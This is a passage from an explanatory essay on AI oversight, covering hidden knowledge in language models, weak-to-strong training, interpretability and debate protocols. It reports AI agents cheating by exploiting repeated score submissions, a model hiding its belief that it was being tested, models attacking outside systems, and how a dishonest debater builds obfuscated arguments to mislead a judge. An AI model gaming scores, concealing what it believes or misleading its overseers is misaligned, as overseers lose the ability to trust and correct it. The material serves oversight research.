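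A buyer with unlimited computing power would catch this by checking every possible set of 1,000 groups for one that turns up too often in some collection of products. Random mixing almost never produces such a cluster, so finding one would expose the bank. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sets to check, and Arora and colleagues assume that no efficient method can find the cluster, or even tell a rigged portfolio from a random one.

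On that assumption, pooling can make buyers worse off. If the bank sold its loans directly, the bad ones would cost buyers n. With honest pooling the cost is about n·N/(M√D), and with rigged pooling about n√(N/M). Ignoring constant factors, these are 0.09n and 3n in the example. The usual pooled mortgage contract is less fragile because it deducts the excess defaults instead of stopping payment altogether. Rigging still multiplies the cost by about 33, but only from 0.0009n to 0.03n, so these buyers do better than they would without pooling.

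The assumption about clusters is stronger than P ≠ NP, and Arora and colleagues note that better search methods would weaken their result. They add that an honest bank has no obvious way to prove that its portfolio is clean, and that in some versions of the model buyers can't prove tampering even after losing their money. But they also describe contracts that resist tampering in their simple setting.

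The buyer doesn't know which groups are bad and also has to calculate whether the portfolio contains a cluster of them. Knowing the bad groups would make the calculation easy, because the buyer could just count them in each product. Tampering also puts the missing information into the public record, since a buyer who could find the cluster would learn much of what the bank was hiding. If the bank mixes the loans at random, the portfolio contains no clue to which groups are bad, so no amount of computation on it would identify them.

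### Searching through replies and searching through code

Code can serve the same purpose as the published portfolio. Suppose a program takes a whole number from 1 to n and returns 0 or 1, and an overseer wants to know whether it ever returns 1. The overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that it returns 1 for exactly one number and a 50% chance that it never does.

Suppose first that the overseer can only send numbers and read the replies, as outsiders do with AI models that run on a company's servers. After it has tried half the numbers and received only zeros, the probability that the program returns 1 for some number has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, and the entropy from one bit to about 0.92. Thinking harder about the replies won't reduce the entropy further. This is an information gap, and if the program never returns 1, the overseer can close it completely only by trying every number.

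If the overseer has the program's code instead, the code determines the answer, so the entropy is zero from the start and the only possible gap is a computation gap. The obvious way to close it is to run the program on every number. If n is 2⁴⁰ and each run takes a millionth of a second, both overseers may need about 13 days. Their computers do exactly the same thing, although the overseer without the code is gathering evidence and the one with the code is working out what follows from evidence it already has.

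The code can still help because it may offer a shortcut. If it tests whether 7x = 91, the overseer can solve for x and skip the search. An overseer who sees only replies has no such shortcut, because the number that returns 1 might always be one it hasn't tried. This proves that certainty can take n queries. Nobody has a comparable proof for an overseer who has the code. Deciding whether a given circuit ever returns 1 is NP-complete, so the belief that some circuits offer no shortcut depends on P ≠ NP, which is unproven.

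### What code gives away

Software companies sometimes scramble their code so that customers can run it but can't understand it. Perfect scrambling would make the code worth no more than the replies. Boaz Barak, who later worked on the derivatives result, and six colleagues studied whether this is possible in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). Their definition resembles the one for zero-knowledge. For every efficient program A that reads the scrambled code O(P), there should be an efficient simulator S that can only send queries to P, such that

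Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] ≈ Pr[S with queries to P = 1]

They proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. Their counterexample uses two programs that share two long secret numbers, α and β:

1. The first returns β when its input is α, and 0 for every other input.
2. The second takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

Anyone with code for the first program, however well scrambled, can give it to the second and get a 1. Someone limited to queries has no code to give. Finding α would take a search like the one above, over far too many numbers, so to them the first program looks like one that always returns 0. The code therefore reveals a bit that queries don't, without revealing α. The two programs can be joined into one, with a switch to choose between them. Circuits need a more elaborate construction, because a circuit can't take a full description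 of itself as input. That construction uses one-way functions, but an efficient scrambler would imply that they exist, so the result needs no unproved assumption.

The theorem shows only that some programs, which Barak and colleagues built for the purpose, leak information even when scrambled. It doesn't imply that someone with a program's code can learn whatever they want about it. The 2001 paper also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one a piece of scrambled code came from. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some properties of a neural network can be infeasible to detect from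 its weights.

An overseer often cares less about how a program works than about what it "knows". The extractor in the graph protocol obtained a secret by rerunning the prover with a second question. Suppose instead that a program asks for nothing and outputs y = f(x), where f is a one-way function. It seems the program must have had x at some point. Cryptographers call f *extractable* if, for every efficient program that outputs such a y, there is an efficient extractor that can use the program's code and inputs to produce some x with f(x) = y.

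Bitansky, Canetti, Paneth and Rosen, in *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions* (2014), found that the answer depends on what the program has received from outside. Suppose someone gives it a piece of scrambled code that takes the description of f, chooses x by a secret rule, and returns only f(x). The program can run this code and output a correct y. It computes x every time, but no efficient extractor can recover x, even with every line of the code. The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation for certain circuits and lets the outside code have any polynomial length. If the length has a limit known in advance, Bitansky and colleagues construct functions for which extraction always works, under fairly standard assumptions such as the difficulty of solving large systems of linear equations that contain small random errors.

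A trained network is more like the unfavorable case, since its list of weights is very long and no person wrote it. But ordinary training isn't designed to scramble anything, and these theorems concern the worst case. Only experiments can settle how much an overseer can recover from an ordinary language model.

### Facts that a model stores but rarely states

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models contain more facts than they express. They ran three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions with a single correct answer, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the true answer if it was missing. They scored every candidate, paired each correct answer with each incorrect one, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs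 in which the correct answer scored higher. For example, three correct and five incorrect candidates make 15 pairs, and a scoring method that ranks 12 of them correctly gets 0.8.

The external scores used only probabilities that a user could observe, including the probability of "True" when the researchers asked the model whether an answer was correct. The internal score came from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state. The researchers trained this classifier on about 2,000 other questions, so it couldn't have learned the tested facts from its training labels.

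The internal score was higher for all three models, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it.

This classifier is a very simple reporter, but it could recognize the right answer only because the researchers had put it on the list, which an overseer may not be able to do. When they used the classifier to choose among only the sampled answers, accuracy improved by 12% over the model's default answers. They estimate that it could have improved by another 40% if the model had generated the answers that the classifier could recognize. They also compared the internal score only with the external scores they tried, although their definition of hidden knowledge requires it to beat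 every possible external score.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate facts that a model never stored in training from facts it stored but can't retrieve. This is the distinction between missing information and missing computation, applied to the inside of a model. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, eight times per question, with and without reasoning.

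They count a fact as stored if the model, without reasoning, completes the original passage or answers a question placed directly after it more than half the time. They count the fact as known only if the model usually answers correctly in all four versions of the question, which vary its wording and direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first concert but not which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

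GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions. Models were no worse at reversed questions when they could pick the answer from a list, which suggests that they had stored the fact but had trouble retrieving it.

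Part of the gap between stored and known comes from the definitions, since storage requires only one success out of two and knowledge requires four out of four. The gains from reasoning are harder to attribute to the definitions, because the same strict test applies with and without reasoning.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds two mechanisms by which reasoning helps with questions that involve no real steps. First, the extra words give the model more room to compute, regardless of what they mean. Second, the model writes down related facts, which make the answer easier to retrieve, though inventing a related fact makes a false final answer more likely. The first mechanism is awkward for an overseer who reads the reasoning to find out how the model reached an answer, because some of the useful computation may have nothing to do with the meaning of the words.

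The difference between stored and retrievable facts also matters when developers want a model to forget something. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had been through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the methods appear to leave the knowledge in the weights and only make it harder to reach.

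### Teaching a strong model with weak labels

If a strong model has knowledge that it doesn't use, imperfect training labels might be enough to bring it out. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. They measured the result by the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

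The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers over the teacher's, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap when it was trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

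The teacher's labels can't contain facts the teacher lacks. When the method works, the labels probably point the student toward a distinction it already represents, such as the difference between true and false statements. They can't help with something neither model has any evidence about, like the unseen coin.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

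Several of their methods relied on the student's internal state. One searched that state, without using any labels, for a direction that seemed to separate true from false, then gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with it. It reached a PGR of 0.93. Another used a version of epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure, to soften the labels on examples from which the student had learned little. It reached a PGR of 0.62.

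The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but a second worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's own judgments well enough.

The agents also had information about the correct labels that a real overseer would lack. They never saw the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each score they received revealed something about the right answers. Wen and colleagues report that unlimited submissions made cheating worse, and that only very strict limits suppressed it. An overseer can't provide such scores when the models know more than anyone who could label the data, so the 0.97 is better evidence that the student contained the knowledge than that weak supervision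 alone can find it.

### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers try to understand a neural network from its internal activity. For years, many thought single neurons were mostly unreadable because each one mixed unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes this, arguing that the famous examples came from flawed network designs and weak tools, and that what looks like an arbitrary mixture is usually one concept that has branched into related ones. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable. From early checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction in which a neuron can be active) have one main job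 and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on where one sets the thresholds.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The two estimates can both be right, because someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections combine those responses into an answer.

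Some of the largest teams have stopped making a complete explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). Anthropic's team had aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how these produce behavior, but a full account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

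One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate real misbehavior, including attacks on outside computer systems, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

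Lindsey is more optimistic about translating a model's internal activity into text, which is proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn a snapshot of the model's activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second receives only the description and learns to rebuild the numbers from it. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label what the activity means.

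In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed its findings with other methods. AI agents given the tool were also better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.

This translation needs far less computation than a full explanation of the network, but the overseer may not be able to trust it. Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. The second copy only has to recover the numbers, and it might do so from wording that a human reader would take to mean something else. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the description contains information about the activity, but not that the overseer has understood it correctly. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools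 of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

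## What debate proves about hard computations and about private facts

An overseer who can't read a network's internals may still be able to judge its answers by having a second AI system, about as capable as the first, look for mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to do this through a game. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answers directly.

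"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison of destinations would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The judge sees only one path through it and relies on each debater to have chosen the best reply available. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska.

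The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this holds in any real setting, but they prove that honesty wins in an idealized version, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible statement.

### Debate and PSPACE

A judge limited to polynomial time can answer some questions alone. With one AI system to propose solutions, it can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check, as with the factors of RSA-896. A second system that replies to the first lets it answer questions of the form "is there a move that works against every reply?" Each further turn adds another layer:

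∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here q is the question, Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ ("there is"), Bob chooses those marked ∀ ("for every"), and H is the judge's check at the end. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in *PSPACE*, as interactive proofs can. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Because a computer can reuse its memory, n bits can pass through as many as 2ⁿ states, so solving these problems can take a very long time.

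One such question is whether White can force a win in chess with a limit on the number of moves. Two perfect players can settle it with a single game, and the judge only has to know the rules.

Counting primes is another example. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She then has to say how many are below 8. If she correctly says four, she is committed to three between 8 and 15, where there are only two, so Bob challenges that half. She then says one of the three is between 8 and 11, which leaves two between 12 and 15, and Bob challenges that claim. After two more rounds she is committed to 15 being prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. For primes below 2⁴⁰⁰, the debate takes 400 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number.

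Bob, however, has to know which half contains the false count. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes about 2 to the power of n/2 steps, or roughly 10⁶⁰ when n is 400. The theorem assumes that the debaters can do that much computation. It shows what a judge with limited computation can decide with the debaters' help, but not whether any real system could play the game.

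### One step out of a billion

*Cross-examination* began as a way to deal with evasive people. In 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between humans about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020) that dishonest debaters made vague claims and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team therefore let debaters question earlier copies of their opponent, which couldn't know how the debate had continued. They could only approximate this with people, but a developer can easily copy an AI model.

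In later theorems, cross-examination mostly takes a simpler form, in which one debater writes out a whole computation, the other names a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to work out how many bits a judge has to read. It represents the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. One debater, Alice, argues that the final output is 0, and the other, Bob, argues that it is 1.

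1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final output, he can name that gate instead.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, then the gate's value and its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the value is wrong or if he has correctly pointed to a final output of 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

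If the true output is 1, Alice can't end with a 0 unless she breaks the rule for some gate, and Bob can find that gate by repeating the computation. If the true output is 0, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no broken gate to name. Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits and checking it takes three more, so the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 for a billion gates.

For example, suppose the input is the four bits 1, 0, 1, 1, and the question is whether an odd number of them are 1. One gate compares the first two bits and outputs 1 because they differ. Another compares the last two and outputs 0 because they match. A third compares these results and outputs 1, so the answer is yes. If Alice wants the final output to be 0, she can write 1 for the second gate, which makes a 0 from the third gate look right. Bob names the second gate, and the judge sees that the last two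 input bits are both 1, so that gate should output 0.

The judge's own checking is also a computation, so Alice can write out its steps too and let Bob look for the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that for every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only about a constant times log n bits, where n is the length of the input. They also prove the converse, if the judge may have advice that depends only on n. Their example of reading only around 20 bits for a million-bit input is too optimistic as a general figure, because 20 is close to the minimum when every input bit matters. If the judge's original check needs n³ gates, the formula gives about 63 bits.

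The paper's definitions are inconsistent about whether the debaters see the input. The debaters must see it, because Alice couldn't evaluate the gates without it. The judge must also be able to read any bit of the input, even though it reads only one or two.

### Two worlds with the same transcript

If the judge can't read the four bits, Alice can claim that the last one is 0, Bob can claim that it is 1, and the judge can't tell who is right.

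A short proof shows that no set of rules can help a judge who has no access to the input and can't check any evidence the debaters offer. Let w₀ and w₁ be two possible worlds that both fit everything the judge knows, with the correct answer 0 in w₀ and 1 in w₁. Alice always argues for 0 and Bob for 1. Let A be the strategy an honest Alice would use in w₀, and B the strategy an honest Bob would use in w₁.

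- In w₀, Alice tells the truth with strategy A. Bob lies by using strategy B, as if the world were w₁.
- In w₁, Bob tells the truth with strategy B. Alice lies by using strategy A, as if the world were w₀.

The debaters play the same two strategies in both worlds, so they produce the same transcript. The judge therefore gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one. If the debaters or the judge randomize, the transcripts have the same probability distribution in both worlds. A judge that is right with probability p in w₀ is then right with probability 1 − p in w₁, so it can't be right more than half the time in both.

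The proof holds however long the debate lasts and however much the judge can compute. Cross-examining copies of the liar doesn't help either, because they can all describe the same world that might have been real. The judge's evidence fits two worlds with different answers exactly when it leaves the question open, which is the definition of an information gap.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use nearly the same construction to prove how much a judge has to read when every input bit can matter. For each bit, they take two inputs that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers, and build one transcript that fits both. A judge that doesn't read the bit gets one of the two wrong. With a million input bits, a judge that reads at most 16 bits per debate can read no more than 65,535 positions across all possible debates, so it fails in this way for at least 93% of the bits.

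This minimum follows from missing information alone and is easy to prove. Minimums that depend on the difficulty of the computation are much harder to prove. A proof that a specific problem whose solutions are quick to check requires log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best such result they cite is about 5n gates.

The two-worlds argument fails if the judge can check what the debaters show it. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of a source that is too large for the judge to read, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, but only if the debaters can't falsify what they reveal. They note that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. An honest debater with genuine quotations can show the judge something that exists in only one of the two worlds.

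Audits work by changing the debaters' rewards. Suppose the judge can't see the coin during the debate, but an inspector uncovers it in one case out of 100. A debater caught lying loses 200 times the reward for a win, so lying loses it the value of two wins on average and gains it at most one. The liar could still produce the same transcript, but training would no longer reward it for doing so. The same idea appears in methods for checking claims about data that the verifier has only sampled.

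A fact may also leave a trace that is hard to fake. If a camera signs each picture with a secret cryptographic key, an honest debater can show a signed picture of the coin, and the judge can check the signature with the matching public key. The proof assumes that a liar can do whatever the honest debater would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Here the liar would have to forge a signature, which takes more computation than the liar has, so the judge can learn a private fact.

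Evidence of this kind can settle a question without debate. Barnes and colleagues dropped a puzzle about slinkies because videos clearly showed what happens but none of their debaters could explain why. They don't expect debate to work when a debater has evidence for a claim but doesn't understand why it's true.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Under Irving and colleagues' theorem, an honest debater could have to do exponential work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The protocols represent human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question in one step. The oracle can also stand for search results or sensor readings. During training, the debaters predict the oracle's answers, so only the judge's queries take up human time.

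If a computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge has to ask doesn't grow with T. The protocol is again cross-examination, and the steps Bob can dispute include Alice's predictions of human judgments. A single prover isn't enough, because ordinary interactive proofs require an exactly defined problem, and the theorem that they can verify any problem in PSPACE fails once the computation can consult a black box.

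Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and gives an AI system a plan for reviewing the studies. One instruction is to exclude any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Alice excludes a study and estimates that a person would find such a flaw with probability ¾. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge that study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

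Small errors in many such probabilities could add up, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a constant K to limit how much the final answer can depend on those probabilities. The number of judgments grows with K². Even when K is 1, the numbers in their written protocol require roughly 20 million samples for the disputed step, so keeping K constant doesn't yet make the protocol practical. They also used the proof assistant Lean to check a version of the theorem that has different numbers.

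The oracle treats an opinion about a study and a thermometer reading alike, so debate can reduce the observations an overseer needs as well as the thinking. Suppose a claim about contaminated ground depends on 500 soil samples at $20,000 each. If both debaters already know what the samples would show, Bob can name the one that Alice has misreported, and the overseer can drill there for $20,000 instead of spending $10 million to drill everywhere. But the overseer must be able to drill at any of the 500 sites, or Alice can misreport a sample that nobody can check.

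Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that for debate to work, someone must also be able to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, even if no person ever reads most of them. Brown-Cohen (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, argues that this written-out version should exist in principle, because human judgment is also a computation, and one kind of computer can usually imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown may still be far too large. A model might answer in a few steps with a shortcut it learned in training, while the argument a person could follow might be as long as the training data.

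One solution is to expand only the part in dispute. Suppose Alice's argument uses a million shortcuts, and each would take a million steps to explain. The full explanation would have 10¹² steps. If she writes out the shortcuts, lets Bob choose one, and explains only that one, she writes two million steps. But Bob may not know which one to choose.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described what they called *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know that such an argument's conclusion is wrong, so there must be a mistake, but neither can find it.

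Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the same series as RSA-896, is prime. Quick tests show that it isn't, without revealing its factors. A dishonest Alice can still claim that it is prime, divide the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claim that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false. If Bob could reliably tell which, he could keep dividing that range in the same way until he had factored the number. If he guesses, he will almost certainly choose a range where Alice is right, and lose.

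Both debaters share this computation gap. RSA-2048 determines where the mistake is, so the conditional entropy of its location is zero, but finding it takes more computation than either debater can do. Until September 2026, Alice could have used the same argument for RSA-896. Now Bob would look up the smaller factor and name the range that contains it. In the theorem about PSPACE, the debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could always have found the mistake.

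The judge would see much the same thing if Alice's argument relied on 1,000 delivery receipts, one of them forged, and neither debater knew which. Both debaters would be missing information, and a faster computer wouldn't help Bob find the forgery unless it left some sign in the receipts. In either case, the judge hears that the argument probably contains a mistake, but almost every step it checks is correct.

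Barnes and Christiano think their version of the factoring example would be easy to deal with, since an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. They worried more that they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. To construct one, a dishonest debater looks for a smaller claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

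Honest arguments can look similar. In the physics debates, some had about 30 claims before the debaters were halfway through, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favor the honest side. If an argument needs 100 independent claims and each is 99% likely, the chance that they are all true is about 37%.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish little more than they could have verified themselves. If the debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called *MA*, which covers claims with a short proof that a checker can test efficiently using random numbers. Debate can still save the judge from reading the whole proof.

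They also distinguish knowing something by reasoning step by step from knowing it by generalizing from data. Debate checks the reasoning, so, like iterated amplification, it has difficulty with knowledge such as a programmer's intuition about code. This difficulty may arise when a model relies on patterns in its training data, even if the overseer has that data too.

Brown-Cohen suggests that Bob could sometimes expose Alice by making up a problem. He multiplies two primes he has chosen, gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice, and asks whether a certain range contains a factor. If the copy claims that it doesn't, Bob shows the factor. But for some problems, nobody knows how to make a realistic example with a known answer. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could say it doesn't know. Brown-Cohen and Irving had no proof that admitting ignorance about one problem should count against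 Alice's claims about another.

### Probabilities in place of accusations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the *prover*, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the *estimator*, now only has to give the probability that each one is true, instead of finding the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A human judges the last, smallest claim. Alice's reward grows with Bob's error, but only if she is right about its direction.

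Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into eight ranges. Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Alice's main claim is then certainly false, although each of her smaller claims, that a particular range contains no factor, is 87.5% likely to be true. To gain much, she would have to know where Bob is wrong, and she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range at random, it probably contains no factor, and Bob was off by only an eighth. If she divides that range into eight, he is likely to be off by at most 1/64.

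Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any given Alice there is a Bob who can do this on average, with computation comparable to hers. His probabilities can be wrong as long as Alice can't tell them from the truth, much as a verifier in a zero-knowledge proof can't tell a simulated conversation from a real one. But the computation required grows quickly with the number of claims in each round. For q claims it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten.

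An honest Alice now has a problem, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every one of her claims. The protocol can promise her a win only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of the smaller claims is wrong with probability at most ε,

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ · ε

The original version of the paper defined stability differently, in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

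Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies do. Her conclusion would be false if a sixth of all the studies were wrong, which is a quarter of those on her side. That is an error rate of ¼, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct, a single mistake in a random place ruins the conclusion, even though each step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

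If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses. The protocol may therefore reject a true claim, but it doesn't reward her for a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people should distrust conclusions that depend on many uncertain judgments all being right. But many safety claims seem to have this form. For example, a program has no back door only if none of its parts has one. To defend that claim, Alice would need another kind of argument, with enough overlapping evidence that a few mistakes wouldn't defeat it.

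*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice gives her own answers to the smaller claims, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, she loses. Otherwise he picks a claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues there. If Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching her, so the parties repeat the debate many times.

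With ρ = 4 and five levels, that chance is one in 1,024, and about 4,700 repetitions would catch her 99% of the time. If each level has 99 claims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Bob never has to know which claim is false. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. The guarantee applies to every question, whereas the earlier protocol's guarantee applied only on average.

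Li and colleagues also prove, again using two worlds, that no debate of this kind can do much better. They start with one set of human judgments and change some of them to flip the conclusion, choosing the changes so that a checker that asks m questions has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of noticing. In the example, a checker needs at least 922 questions to be right 95% of the time in both worlds. A checker that can't ask any questions does no better than guessing, as in the original two-worlds argument.

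This proof needs no unproved assumption about hard computations because it treats human judgments as facts that a checker can learn only by asking. But a judgment is also the result of a computation in someone's head, and debaters might understand how that computation works, just as an overseer might read a program instead of only sending it numbers. By modeling people as black boxes, the theory turns part of a computation gap into an information gap. Li and colleagues conclude that future protocols will have to drop the black-box assumption to go further.

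### Oversight as a matter of degree

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that researchers pay too much attention to actions that people could never understand. A more central problem, he says, is that AI systems take many actions that a person could eventually understand, but only with more effort than overseers can spare. If a system proposes 10,000 code changes a day and its overseers have 100 hours to review them, they have 36 seconds for each. They will miss a back door that any of them could have found in a week.

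On this view, methods like debate are meant to get better oversight for the same money. Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from systems that are not much smarter than people. Such a system seems unlikely to be able to take a dangerous action that its developers would miss even if they spent the project's whole budget on checking it. For extremely subtle actions, it no longer matters whether checking is too expensive or impossible. A co-author of the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate agreed in a comment and called that paper's setting the purest quantitative case for debate.

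This fits computation gaps well, and also missing facts that an overseer could buy. It even fits obfuscated arguments, since a larger budget would let the debaters find more of the flaws. It doesn't fit a coin that stays hidden, because a judge that spends a thousand times as much on the debate is still wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. If inspectors can sometimes uncover the coin, the number of inspections again depends on the budget.

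Shlegeris also points out that oversight can fail because it comes too late. An inspector who uncovers the coin next month can still penalize a debater that lied about it, which may make later debates more honest. But the inspection won't help an overseer who has to decide today whether to allow an action that depends on the coin.

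## Checking claims about data the verifier has only sampled

An overseer that can inspect only some of the data is limited in how many facts it can check, as well as in how much it can compute. Suppose an AI system labels a million medical records, and the overseer can check the true label of any record but has time for only 300. If more than 1% of the labels are false, 300 random checks will find at least one of them with a probability of at least 95%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. If only one label is false, the probability of finding it is 300 in a million, or 0.03%, and the overseer would have to check 950,000 records to raise it to 95%. A small sample can therefore support the claim that at least 99% of the labels are right, but not the claim that all of them are.

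The number of checks needed depends on the error rate, not the number of records, so 300 checks would also be enough for a billion records. The checks work because the system, too, lacks information. It has to commit to its labels before it has access to the overseer's choice of records. Without a second debater to point out a false label, the overseer can find it only by chance.

### Proofs about inputs too large to read

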